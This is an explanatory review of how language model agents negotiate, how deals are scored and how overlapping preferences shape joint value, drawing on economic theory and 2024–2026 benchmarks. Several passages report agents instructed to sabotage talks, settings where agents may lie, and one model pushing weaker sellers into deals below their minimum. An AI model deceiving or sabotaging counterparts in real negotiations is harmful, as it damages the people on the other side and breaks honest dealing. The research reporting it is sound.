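# Preference overlap and deal-making success in negotiations between language model agents

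## How do language model agents negotiate, and how is a deal scored?

Negotiation is the search for an agreement that every party prefers to having none. Economists have modelled it mathematically since the 1950s, and business schools teach it through role-play. Researchers have recently run the same exercises with language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text. A language model agent is a language model with standing instructions (its prompt), a record of the conversation so far and a fixed set of actions. In a negotiation, it can usually send a message, make an offer, accept an offer or walk away.

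In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long market in which its Claude models bought and sold goods for about seventy people. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026, *Who Should Know What?*). How well two such agents do should depend partly on what each one wants. Preference overlap is how far their preferences fit together, both in whether they want the same outcome on an issue and in whether they give the issues the same weight. In most experiments, an agent "wants" something only in that its prompt attaches points or money to it.

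### A job offer, step by step

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) uses New Recruit, a hiring exercise from management training. One agent plays a human-resources manager and the other a job candidate. They have to agree on seven terms, each with four to six options, which makes 75,000 possible contracts. Each agent's prompt contains a private table of the points that agent earns for every option. The researchers instruct both agents to maximise their own points and never to disclose them.

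| Term | Manager's favourite (points) | Candidate's favourite (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $30,000 (4,800) | $44,000 (4,800) |
| Location | Los Angeles (2,800) | El Paso (2,800) |
| Start date | 1 August (4,000) | 1 October (1,200) |
| First-year vacation | none (1,200) | 10 days (4,000) |
| First salary review | after a year (1,500) | after a month (2,500) |
| Start of insurance | after three months (225) | on hiring (900) |
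| Training budget | $2,500 (1,800) | $2,500 (3,000) |

The points fall in steps from an agent's favourite option to zero at the other end of the scale.

Both agents also have an alternative if they don't reach a deal. The manager knows of another applicant worth 4,500 points, and the candidate has another employer's offer, also worth 4,500. These 4,500 points are each agent's reservation value, which is what it gets without a deal and so the least it should accept. Negotiation textbooks call the alternative itself a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

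The agents then take turns. On each turn, an agent writes a message in ordinary language and can fill in a form with a value for each of the seven terms. Two more fields let it accept the other side's terms or leave for its outside option. Either choice ends the negotiation immediately, as does running out of turns or time. The experimenters then score the deal by looking up the final contract in both tables, so they don't need a judge to decide how good it was.

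*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) separates offers from messages because a price mentioned in free conversation might be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Its agents haggle over the price of a single item for up to ten rounds, using one software command for offers and another for messages. The agents in the earlier *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) had no separate command for offers and signalled a deal with a fixed phrase. Both agents could use the phrase without agreeing on the same terms, so the researchers also had to check the agents' private notes.

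The agreement rate can depend heavily on whether a negotiation is limited by turns or by time. Sehgal and colleagues had two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, an OpenAI model from late 2025, negotiate with a limit of five to nine turns, and the copies reached agreement in 98% to 100% of runs. When the researchers replaced the turn limit with a deadline of four to six minutes, announced only at the start, the agreement rate was 4%. It was 32% when they added the remaining time to every message. The point tables were identical throughout, so a failure to agree does not by itself show that two agents want incompatible things.

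### Opposed, tradeable and compatible issues

Salary in New Recruit is an opposed issue, meaning that one side gains what the other loses. The two sides' scores add up to 4,800 points at every salary on the list, so the agents can only decide how to split them. Location works the same way with 2,800 points.

The two sides also want opposite things on start date and vacation. The manager wants an early start and no vacation, and the candidate wants the reverse, but they weight the two issues differently. If they split both down the middle, with a start on 1 September and five days off, each side gets 2,600 points from the two issues. If the candidate instead starts on 1 August and takes ten days off, each side gets 4,000. Issues like these are tradeable, meaning both sides gain if each yields on what matters less to it. The trade is easiest to make when the agents bargain over all the terms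 together. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) calls this a package deal and contrasts it with settling issues separately, either in parallel or one after another. An agent that must fix the start date before anyone mentions vacation has to concede without knowing what it will get in return.

The training budget is a compatible issue, because both sides want $2,500. Davidson and colleagues illustrate the difference between opposed and compatible issues with two people sharing a pizza. Dividing the slices is an opposed issue if both are hungry, while the amount of cheese is a compatible issue if both like cheese. Both sides should be able to gain on a compatible issue without conceding anything, but neither agent sees the other's table, so an agent that presumes a conflict may settle for $1,500 and count it as a fair compromise.

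The zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that give both sides at least their reservation values. A contract with the manager's preferred option on every term falls outside it, because the candidate would get only 3,000 points, all from the training budget. Another contract compromises on every term: $39,000, Albuquerque, 1 September, five days' vacation, a review after three months, insurance after one month and $1,500 for training. It gives the manager 8,275 points and the candidate 10,500, which puts it well inside the zone.

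The contract is still poor, because both sides would score higher if they kept the salary and location, gave the manager the August start, gave the candidate the vacation, review and insurance terms, and raised the training budget to $2,500. The manager would then score 9,600 and the candidate 14,200, for a total of 23,800, the highest that any contract in the exercise can reach. Lowering the salary to $30,000 would change the scores to 12,000 and 11,800 without changing the total.

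A deal is on the Pareto frontier if no other deal gives one side more without giving the other less. The compromise contract lies inside the frontier, and both versions of the better one lie on it. Some contracts with a slightly lower total are also on the frontier. For example, if the manager already has the $30,000 salary, Los Angeles and the August start, moving the salary review from one month to two gives 13,700 and 9,900. The total is only 23,600, but the contract is still on the frontier.

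Many tests have the agents bargain over price alone. If a buyer will pay up to $100 and a seller will take no less than $60, the zone of possible agreement runs from $60 to $100. The surplus, which is the value a deal creates beyond what both sides would have without it, is $40 at any price in that zone. A wide zone makes agreement easier, but it doesn't mean that the two sides' preferences overlap, because on price alone they always want opposite things. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *From Chats to Markets* that changing the price only moves surplus from one side to the other, while other terms can create surplus when the two sides weight them differently.

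### How researchers score the result

The simplest score is the deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement. It used to distinguish models well. By the looser of two counts that Davidson and colleagues used in 2024, GPT-4 reached agreement with a copy of itself in 28% of games and Claude 2 in 61%. Recent models close nearly every feasible deal in tests with a turn limit, so the deal rate is now much less useful for comparing them. A higher rate is also not always better. In 200 of the 600 product listings that Bergemann and colleagues use, no price suits both sides, so any agreement means that at least one side accepted a price it should have refused.

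The share of surplus measures how a deal divides the gains. At a price of $90 in the example above, the seller gains $30 and the buyer $10, which is 75% and 25% of the surplus.

Joint value is the sum of what the deal is worth to each side, and researchers usually report it as a percentage of the highest possible sum. The percentage depends on whether they count all the points or only those above the two sides' reservation values. The compromise contract in New Recruit is worth 18,775 of 23,800 points (79%) by the first method and 9,775 of 14,800 (66%) by the second. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the second method. In its job-offer exercise, 23 pairs of business students averaged 87.4% of the maximum. Without added planning tools, pairs of GPT-5 agents averaged 96.0% and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents averaged 80.0%.

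Adding two people's points together also assumes that a point is worth the same to both. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by stating everything in money. In point-based exercises, the total depends on how the designers scaled the points tables. In New Recruit, for example, the candidate can earn up to 19,200 points, but the manager can earn at most 16,325. The Pareto frontier avoids the problem because finding it doesn't require comparing one side's points with the other's.

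A high total can still go almost entirely to one side. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) therefore sets two other measures beside the sum: the score of the worst-off party, and the product of all the scores. Gains of 4 and 4 have the same sum as gains of 2 and 6, but a higher product, 16 against 12. Erdogan and colleagues use a version of the product for price bargaining, the normalised Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash. With a buyer's value v, a seller's cost c and a price p, it is

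4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

An equal split scores 1 and a failure to agree scores 0. In the $60-to-$100 example, a price of $80 scores 1 and a price of $90 scores 0.75. Because the formula combines agreement and fairness in one number, different outcomes can produce the same average. A hundred deals at $90 average 0.75, and so do 75 even splits and 25 failures. Erdogan and colleagues therefore report the deal rate and the score among completed deals separately.

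*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of how much a deal rate can hide. The experiment uses 40 scenarios with five issues each: two tradeable, one opposed with equal weights, one compatible and one of little importance to either side. Each side's scoring table adds up to 100 points, and its reservation value is 30% of its maximum. Each issue has five options, which makes 3,125 possible packages, few enough for a computer to score them all and find the exact frontier. Agents from two model families negotiated 160 times.

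The agents agreed in 96.2% of the negotiations, politely and in about six turns. Yet the average deal lost 20.5% of the joint value on offer, and only 0.7% of deals lay on the frontier. The frontier figure exaggerates how poor the deals were, because a package one point short counts as a miss, just as a terrible one does. A comparison with chance is more informative. A package drawn at random from those both sides would accept lies on the frontier 1.1% of the time and loses 24.1% of the joint value. The agents did slightly better than chance on value but no better at reaching the frontier. Every scenario had the same mix of issues, so these figures cover roughly one level of preference overlap and cannot show the effect of more or less overlap.

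### Who sits on the other side

An agent's score depends on its opponent, and researchers choose the opponent according to what they want to learn.

In self-play, copies of the same model negotiate with each other. The New Recruit results above come from self-play, as do the percentages for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Self-play is useful for studying joint value, because it tests whether two agents with the same habits can find the trades open to them. It is little use for measuring bargaining strength, because whatever one copy wins the other loses. Davidson and colleagues warn that a cooperative model may look good against itself and then lose heavily to a model that takes advantage of it, and that a model that does badly against its own copy may still beat weaker ones.

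Pairing different models shows which ones get better deals. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations in which five models played buyer and seller against one another and against themselves. Such designs need careful balancing because the role and the first move can each favour one side. In their protocol the seller always posts the opening price, so a model's results as seller are hard to interpret without its results as buyer. Even with good balancing, a bad outcome is hard to explain, because a deal may fail through one model's refusal to concede, the other's mistakes or the way the two react to each other.

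*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes that ambiguity with a scripted counterpart. The counterpart has a hidden reservation price, a degree of urgency and a stance ranging from conciliatory to aggressive. Fixed formulas determine when it accepts, how far it concedes and when it leaves, and a language model only puts each move into words. Every agent tested faced the same 1,800 episodes. Where a deal was possible, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3%. With failures counted as zero, Doubao took 52% of the surplus on average and Claude took 69%. Since both faced identical counterparts, the difference must come from the agents. The scripted counterpart is less realistic, however, because formulas cannot be flattered or confused as another model might be. The test also covers only price,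 so it cannot show whether an agent would notice a tradeable or compatible issue.

### Gains for both sides, deadlock and exploitation

When a deal that benefits both sides exists, a negotiation goes well if both agents end up clearly above their reservation values. The percentage of the maximum joint value they achieve measures how well it went.

Deadlock is a failure to agree when a mutually beneficial deal exists. An agent is right to walk away when the zone of possible agreement is empty, so a low deal rate counts as deadlock only if the researchers know that mutually beneficial deals were possible.

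Exploitation means that one side takes most of the surplus through greater skill, deception or the other side's errors. It is the hardest of these outcomes to establish, because a lopsided split can have other causes. In the better New Recruit contract with the $39,000 salary, the candidate takes 66% of the surplus, largely because the candidate's table has more points on the terms where the manager loses few by conceding. Establishing exploitation requires either knowing what another agent would have obtained in the same role or finding the deception or error in the transcript.

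## What should overlapping preferences do to a deal, in theory?

Preference overlap can help or hurt a deal, depending on what the two sides agree about. If they want the same outcome on an issue, both can have it. But when they want opposite outcomes, agreeing about which issue matters most hurts them, because they can't each concede the issue they care less about in exchange for the one they care more about.

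### The most that two sides can get

In research on automated negotiation, each side usually has a weight for every issue and a score from 0 to 1 for every option, and its value for a deal is the sum of the weighted scores. Each side's weights sum to 1, as in *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026). Suppose a customer with weight a_k on issue k negotiates with a supplier whose weight on that issue is b_k.

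On an opposed issue, let x be the customer's score. If the options run in even steps from one side's favourite to the other's, the supplier's score is 1 − x, and the joint value of the issue is

a_k x + b_k (1 − x) = b_k + (a_k − b_k) x

The joint value rises with x if the customer weights the issue more heavily and falls with x if the supplier does. It is therefore highest, at max(a_k, b_k), when the side that cares more gets its favourite option. On a compatible issue, both sides score 1 at the same option, so the joint value there is a_k + b_k.

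The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. Adding up over all issues, and using the fact that each side's weights sum to 1, gives the highest joint value when every issue is opposed:

Σ max(a_k, b_k) = 1 + ½ Σ |a_k − b_k|

A compatible issue contributes both weights to this total instead of only the larger one, which raises the total by min(a_k, b_k). The same rule works on raw points. In New Recruit, adding the larger figure on each of the six opposed terms to both figures for the training budget gives 23,800, the maximum for that exercise.

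Suppose the customer and the supplier now negotiate over a delivery date and a payment date, and each divides 100 points between the two by importance. The customer wants early delivery and late payment, and the supplier wants the reverse. If the customer puts 80 points on delivery and 20 on payment, while the supplier puts 20 on delivery and 80 on payment, they can agree on early delivery and early payment. Each gets 80 points, or 160 together. Meeting in the middle on both dates would give them only 50 each. If both put 80 points on delivery and 20 on payment, every deal gives them 100 points together, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

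Suppose instead that the supplier also wants early delivery, perhaps to clear its warehouse. Delivery becomes a compatible issue, and the totals change:

| Compatible issues | Different priorities (80/20 and 20/80) | Same priorities (both 80/20) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 100 |
| Delivery only | 180 | 180 |
| Payment only | 180 | 120 |
| Both | 200 | 200 |

This pair loses 60 points by having the same priorities if they disagree about delivery, and loses nothing if they agree about it. An experiment that combined both kinds of overlap into one similarity score could therefore find no effect even though both matter.

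The highest joint value also affects whether any deal is possible. Suppose each side has an outside offer worth 60 points. With different priorities and two opposed issues, a deal worth 80 points to each side beats both offers. With the same priorities, the two sides have only 100 points to share, so the zone of possible agreement is empty and both should walk away. If the outside offers were worth 20 points each, a deal would be possible in both cases. Similar priorities should therefore reduce the number of deals only when the outside offers are fairly good.

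### Dividing the value

All these totals depend on how each side's points are scaled. Doubling every number in the customer's table would not change the customer's choices, but if both sides had the same priorities on two opposed issues, the total would be highest, at 200, when the customer got everything. Giving each side 100 points removes the arbitrary scale but assumes that the two sides' ideal deals are equally valuable. A customer who will go bankrupt without the delivery gets the same 100 points as one who would merely like to have it.

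John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950 avoids the comparison. If u and w are the two sides' values from a deal, and d and e are their reservation values, the solution is the deal that maximises

(u − d)(w − e)

among deals that leave neither side worse off. Doubling the customer's numbers doubles every product, so the same deal still wins. Nash derived the formula from four requirements. The chosen deal must lie on the Pareto frontier, sides in identical positions must get equal gains, changes of scale must not matter, and removing deals that the two sides would not have chosen must not change the outcome.

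For price bargaining, Erdogan and colleagues normalise this product by dividing it by its largest possible value. In exercises with several issues, researchers can measure how far a deal's two scores lie from the Nash solution, as *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* does.

The Nash solution also gives a baseline for judging lopsided deals. If the customer and supplier have the same priorities and 100 points to share, and only the customer has an outside offer, worth 40 points, the solution gives the customer 70 and the supplier 30, so each gains 30 over having no deal. An observer who didn't know about the outside offer would think the customer had exploited the supplier.

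### Agents that want only one thing

An agent with a narrow objective puts nearly all its weight on one thing. In the extreme case, two agents divide two goods and each wants only one of them. If they want different goods, both can get everything they want and the joint value is 2, the highest possible. If they want the same good, the joint value is 1, the lowest possible on the frontier.

When a coin toss decides which one good each agent wants, the average joint value is 1.5. If agents instead value both goods, with each agent's weight on the first equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the formula for opposed issues reduces to 1 + |a − b|, where a and b are the two agents' weights on the first good. These weights differ by a third on average, so the average joint value is 1.33. Agents who want only one good do better on average, but they also do badly more often. Half of their pairs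 end up at exactly 1, while only 19% of the pairs that value both goods come within 0.1 of it.

Narrow preferences look even better when there are more goods. Two agents that each want only one of ten goods, chosen at random, want the same one a tenth of the time, and their average joint value is 1.9. Agents that spread their weights at random over ten goods average about 1.47.

These averages assume that the agents choose their targets independently. Agents told to maximise profit or get the best price all have the same target. Their joint value is always 1, no matter how many other goods are available, because neither side wants the others. The average joint value for narrow agents therefore depends on how often their targets coincide.

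A narrow prompt can also leave out things the user cares about. Suppose the customer puts 60 points on late payment and 40 on early delivery, and the supplier puts 80 on early payment and 20 on late delivery. With no outside offers, the Nash solution gives the customer 50 points and the supplier about 67. If the customer's prompt mentions only the payment date, the customer's agent concedes delivery without getting anything in return and presses harder on payment. The Nash solution for the agents' stated goals then gives the customer 37.5 points and the supplier 50, so both are worse off than if the prompt had mentioned delivery.

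So far, twice as much of a good has always been worth twice as much. Often, though, extra units become worth less as an agent gets more. If 100 hours of computing time are available and two agents each have work for only 50, they want the same good but have no conflict. A more gradual decline in value also reduces conflict, but by less. If the value of a share x is its square root, two agents that want only the same good can reach a joint value of 1.41 by splitting it evenly, instead of 1. A goal such as "maximise profit" has no such limit, so a larger supply never settles the conflict. Minimum requirements make conflict worse. If each agent needs 60 of the 100 hours to finish anything, an even split is useless to both, and they would have to take turns or draw lots.

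### Why rational agents can still fail to agree

Nash's solution assumes that both sides know what each deal is worth to the other. Real negotiators usually don't, and each has a reason to hide what a deal is worth to them. A seller who would accept $40 gains by appearing to need $55, as long as the buyer is willing to pay that much. If the buyer also understates what the item is worth to them, the two may fail to agree on a sale that would have benefited both.

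Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that better rules cannot remove this problem. They considered one seller and one buyer of a single item. Each side knows its own value for the item but only the probabilities of the other's. The two values are independent, and every value in each side's range is possible. Both sides want to maximise their expected monetary gain, either can refuse to take part, and no outsider puts in money. If the two ranges overlap, so that trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not, no bargaining procedure can make the traders complete every beneficial trade and no harmful one. The proof only had to rule out procedures in which both sides report their values honestly to a neutral broker, because the equilibrium of any other procedure has the same outcomes as one of these. The result therefore also covers haggling,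 sealed bids and long conversations.

In their example, the seller's cost and the buyer's value each lie anywhere between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. If every beneficial trade went through, a buyer who valued the item at $60 would trade 60% of the time. To keep buyers honest, each extra dollar of value must raise the buyer's expected gain by the probability of trading. Otherwise, the buyer would do better by pretending to value the item slightly less. Averaged over all buyers, this requires an expected gain of at least $16.67. Sellers require the same, so each pair needs at least $33.33. But the trades create only $16.67 per pair on average, including pairs with no beneficial trade, so an outsider would have to supply the other $16.67.

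Without that subsidy, the best possible procedure completes a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25. A simple game can achieve this, in which both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In the equilibrium that the economists Chatterjee and Samuelson found, the seller asks for two-thirds of its cost plus $25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its value plus $8.33. If the buyer's value is $60 and the seller's cost is $40, the buyer offers $48.33 and the seller asks for $51.67, so they miss a deal that would have gained them $20 in total.

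The lost deals are numerous but small, so a low deal rate can coexist with a fairly modest loss of value. A beneficial trade exists for half of all pairs, and 44% of those pairs fail to make it. Yet *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) gives figures that imply the procedure still captures 27/32 of the possible gains, or 84%. The paper also shows that posting a price of $50, which each side can take or leave, would capture 75%.

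Under other distributions, a larger share of the gains can be lost. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best procedure always captures at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher guarantee holds for every pair of distributions. The share lost shrinks in larger markets. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) shows that if a market contains k profitable trades, a procedure that gives up only the least valuable one keeps at least 1 − 1/k of the gains. Nothing need be lost if the buyer's lowest possible value is above the seller's highest possible cost, because any price between them is acceptable to both.

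The theorem concerns only price, so it does not directly address preference overlap, but it suggests that deadlock should be most common when the surplus is small compared with what the two sides don't know about each other. Different priorities and compatible issues enlarge the surplus, so they should help the two sides reach a deal. But they also give each side more to hide, and theory offers little guidance on which effect is larger. According to *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026), there is limited economic analysis of negotiations with several issues, money payments and private information about each issue.

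*How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson et al., 2002) found that buyers and sellers who could talk before bidding captured more of the gains than any equilibrium allows, especially when they talked face to face. They used the conversation to agree on a single price that reflected both their values. The theorem already allows for conversation, so these people must have been more honest, or less focused on money, than it assumes. The same would be true of two language model agents that closed every beneficial deal under this kind of uncertainty.

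### What people assume about the other side

Negotiators can reach poor deals because they misjudge what the other side wants, as well as out of self-interest. They make two kinds of error, one for each part of preference overlap. The fixed-pie assumption, or fixed-sum error, is the belief that the other side has the same priorities, so every gain must come at its expense. The incompatibility error is the belief that the two sides want opposite outcomes on an issue where they want the same one.

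In the delivery example, a customer and supplier with different priorities who make the fixed-sum error may settle on the midpoint for both dates and get 100 points instead of 160. If they both care most about delivery and both want it early, an incompatibility error can lead them to the same midpoints, which give them 100 points instead of 180.

Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found in two studies that most people enter a negotiation expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Negotiators do most of their learning about the scope for joint gains in the first few minutes, and those who learn early earn more than those who learn late. Missing a good trade and overlooking a shared interest were unrelated errors, so a negotiator who avoids the first may still make the second. Thompson and Hastie also separately analyzed comments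 that negotiators made while thinking aloud, and concluded that mistaken beliefs at the start matter less than whether the negotiator corrects them early.

The clearest sign of a mistake is a deal that misses the outcome both sides want on a compatible issue. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) reports that 39% of pairs made this mistake on at least one of the two compatible issues in Thompson's eight-issue exercise. Even negotiators who reached the shared outcome often believed they had beaten the other side on that issue. Language model agents also missed the compatible issue in 76.6% of the deals that Li and colleagues studied.

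Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and found that such agreements were pervasive. Some people settled for less even when they knew their interests were compatible, so better information alone would not have improved those deals. In HC Leadership Essentials' *3 Workplace Negotiation Myths Debunked*, Thompson says that managers in simulated negotiations lose about 20% of the potential mutual gains on average.

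Suspicion can also distort how people read an offer. Bazerman describes a 1990 study in which Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked people to judge an arms-reduction proposal. 56% thought it strongly favoured the Soviet Union when the interviewer attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and 27% thought it favoured the Soviet Union when the interviewer attributed it to President Reagan. A side that discounts offers this way may reject a good trade because the other side proposed it. One of Bazerman's remedies is to make several offers at once that are equally good for oneself, since the other side's reactions reveal its priorities even if it doesn't state them.

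*Goal Setting in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations* (Hossiep, Harnack and Bürkner, 2020) comes closest to directly testing preference overlap in people. It pools experiments to test whether pairs do better when more of the total payoff depends on issues that allow joint gains. For every extra percentage point of the payoff on such issues, pairs realised 0.57 points more of the available joint gains (95% interval 0.07 to 1.07). People seem to find a larger fraction of the gains when there is more to find. But the estimate is imprecise and rests almost entirely on two exercises, a three-issue sale with 23% of the payoff on such issues and an eight-issue version of New Recruit with 63%. Those exercises differ in other ways, including the number of issues, so the difference in results may not come from preference overlap.

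### Predictions for the experiments

The theory and the human evidence suggest several results to look for in negotiations between language model agents:

- Making an opposed issue compatible should never lower the highest joint value. It should raise the deal rate mainly when outside options are good, because otherwise a deal was already possible.
- If all the issues are opposed, agents with different priorities should be able to reach better deals than agents with the same priorities.
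- Deadlock should be most common where the surplus is small and the agents know little about each other's reservation values.
- Pairs of agents with narrow objectives should do very well when their targets differ and badly when they coincide. Narrowness by itself should predict little.
- Agents that wrongly assume a conflict should often still agree, so their mistakes should show up in joint value more than in the deal rate. If ignorance of the other side's preferences is the cause, disclosing them should help.
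- An agent with a better outside option should get more of the total. An uneven split is evidence of exploitation only if it goes beyond that.

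## Which benchmarks test negotiating agents, and how much do their preferences vary?

A direct test of these predictions would repeat the same negotiation and vary only the preference overlap. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules, suit this test because their designers write both sides' preferences. Most designers have instead varied something else, such as the counterpart's temper or the width of the price range, so their results provide mainly indirect evidence about preference overlap.

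### From books and hats to six-party deals

In Deal or No Deal, which Mike Lewis and colleagues released in 2017, two people chat by text to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each has private point values for the items, which add up to ten for the whole set. The values differ from game to game, so the hats one player wants most may be worth nothing to the other. Lewis and colleagues collected thousands of these conversations and trained neural networks on them, which gave researchers a negotiation task in free language that a computer could score.

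CaSiNo, which Kushal Chawla and colleagues released in 2021, gave the players reasons for their preferences. Two people play campsite neighbours who divide three packages each of food, water and firewood, and they can argue from their own needs. A package is worth 5, 4 or 3 points to a player depending on whether that player gives the item high, medium or low priority, and each player's order of priorities is random. Every division is worth 36 points in total if both players have the same order, while the best division is worth 42 if their orders are opposite. The largest possible difference in priorities therefore raises the highest joint value by only a sixth, which makes any effect of overlap hard to detect.

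Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, moved from two parties to six and from people to language models. Their benchmark is often called LLM-Deliberation, after the paper's original title. In the main game, a developer wants to build a sports complex, and the other parties include a funder and an environmental group. They negotiate over five issues, with 720 possible deals. Each agent has a secret scoring table worth up to 100 points and a minimum score. After 24 rounds of messages, the developer proposes a final deal, which passes if it meets the minimum scores of at least five parties, including the developer and the funder. In some versions, one agent has instructions to be greedy or to sabotage the talks.

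Abdelnabi and colleagues note that the game would be more competitive if every party gave top priority to the same issue and wanted very different outcomes on it. They did not test this separately. For each new game, they wrote a new story, new parties and new scores, then adjusted the scores until the game had about as many acceptable deals as the original. A difference in success between two games could come from any of these changes.

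NegotiationArena, a platform Federico Bianchi and colleagues released in 2024, includes games in which models trade resources, divide a sum of money and haggle over a price. Bergemann and colleagues cite it as evidence that models bargain in much the same way whatever the context.

### The price benchmarks of 2026

Several benchmarks from 2026 return to two parties bargaining over a price, with tighter control over the counterpart and the scoring. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament between five models from 2025, and OpenAI's o3 did best as both buyer and seller. On listings where a deal was possible, it took 47% of the surplus and closed 98% of its negotiations as buyer, and took 77% and closed 96% as seller. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest buyer, with 24% of the surplus and an 86% deal rate.

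Tough bargaining therefore did not lose o3 any deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up more of its remaining margin per round than any of them. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than the others. Five models are too few to show which of these behaviors produced the result. Every agent's prompt also advised it on bargaining and recommended opening aggressively, so the models may have differed mainly in how well they followed that advice.

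As a buyer, o3 also seems to have pushed weaker sellers into bad deals. On the 200 listings where no price suits both sides, GPT-4.1 accepted less than its minimum price from o3 in 11.5% of negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%.

TERMS-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, tests an agent against a scripted counterpart. It has three kinds of episode: ordinary ones where a deal is possible, similar ones where the counterpart is in more of a hurry, and ones where no deal is possible. The counterpart follows one of six behaviour patterns. In some, its messages reveal its stance; in others, they reveal little; and in one, it is openly aggressive. The agent is scored on six measures: its share of the surplus with failures counted as zero, its deal rate when a deal is possible, its share of the surplus in completed deals, its agreements when no deal is possible, its errors in guessing the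 counterpart's hidden traits, and its rule violations.

Twelve of the thirteen models closed at least 95% of the feasible deals. Among those twelve, the widest gap in surplus share was 17 points, between Doubao and Claude Opus 4.6. The other model, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, closed 52% of the feasible deals and took 19% of the surplus. A fixed rule that gave up 30% of its remaining room with each offer took 39% of the surplus. Only Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus ever agreed to a deal when none was possible, and it did so in 0.17% of those episodes.

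The counterpart follows known formulas, so Zhang and colleagues could calculate the best possible strategy against it. The strongest models earned about 77% of what that strategy would. Every model did worse when the counterpart's messages revealed its stance, taking a share of the surplus 1 to 6 percentage points smaller than against comparable counterparts whose messages did not. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made their play less steady. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities of the counterpart's hidden traits closed only 1% of its gap to the best strategy, while telling it the actual traits closed the whole gap.

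AgoraBench, by Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, changes the market instead of the counterpart. Its nine settings include sellers with a monopoly, sellers with a bad reputation, payment by instalments, and markets where the buyer can switch to another product. In every setting but the simplest, either side may lie. The score, MERIT, measures only how well the buyer did:

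MERIT = 1.01 (w − p)/(w − c) + 0.88 (a − p)/(a − c) + 1.10 s

Here w is the most the buyer will pay, p the agreed price, c the seller's cost and a the seller's first asking price. The last term, s, is the similarity between the descriptions of the product the buyer wanted and the one it got, with 1 for a perfect match. Suppose the buyer will pay $500, the seller's cost is $400 and the seller first asks for $550. Buying the desired product for $450 gives the buyer half the surplus and a score of 2.20. Paying the full $500 gives it no surplus but still scores 1.40, because it got the right product for less than the first asking price.

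Oh and colleagues chose the weights by asking 180 people which of two negotiations was better. When people preferred one, MERIT ranked it higher about 80% of the time, compared with about 68% for the buyer's profit and 50% for guessing. This supports MERIT as a measure of what buyers like. MERIT leaves out what the seller gained, so it does not measure joint value and would not show whether a substitute product suited both sides better.

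In the more recent experiments, six models from 2025 bought single products from a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller. With a standard prompt that asked them to reason before acting, they closed 96% of deals and had an average MERIT score of 1.58. With a prompt that explained the MERIT formula, they closed 97% and averaged 1.75. Some of that improvement is to be expected, because the prompt told the buyers how they would be scored, but Oh and colleagues report that prices and profits also improved. A third method set the buyer's offers by rule, raising them steadily from half its budget to all of it. It closed only 36% of deals, because the seller often gave up and left.

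### Nearly every deal closed, and little profit

*PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) gives the clearest example of a misleading deal rate. The agent sells a package of optional extras for a Mercedes sedan to a simulated buyer. It sees the list price, the cost (half the list price) and a rough profile of the buyer, such as age band, income band and main use of the car. It does not see how much the buyer would pay, how patient they are or when they will walk out. On each of up to five turns, it can name a price, accept the buyer's counter-offer or leave. Every seller faced the same 7,500 buyers.

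DeepSeek V4 Flash closed 99.0% of its negotiations and earned $6,749 on average, with failures counted as zero. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 closed all 7,500 of its negotiations and earned $4,514, the least of any seller in the main comparison. Qwen3.6 Plus came between them on both measures, so ranking the three language models by deal rate reverses their ranking by profit. A seller that chose its moves at random closed 57.7% and earned $6,572, while a simple rule that started high and conceded in equal steps closed 72.7% and earned $14,774.

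The models almost never bargained. All three reached agreement on the first turn in nearly 99% or more of episodes, so they got no information about what each buyer would have paid. Lei concludes that they put acceptance ahead of profit, although they were prompted not to aim only for quick agreement.

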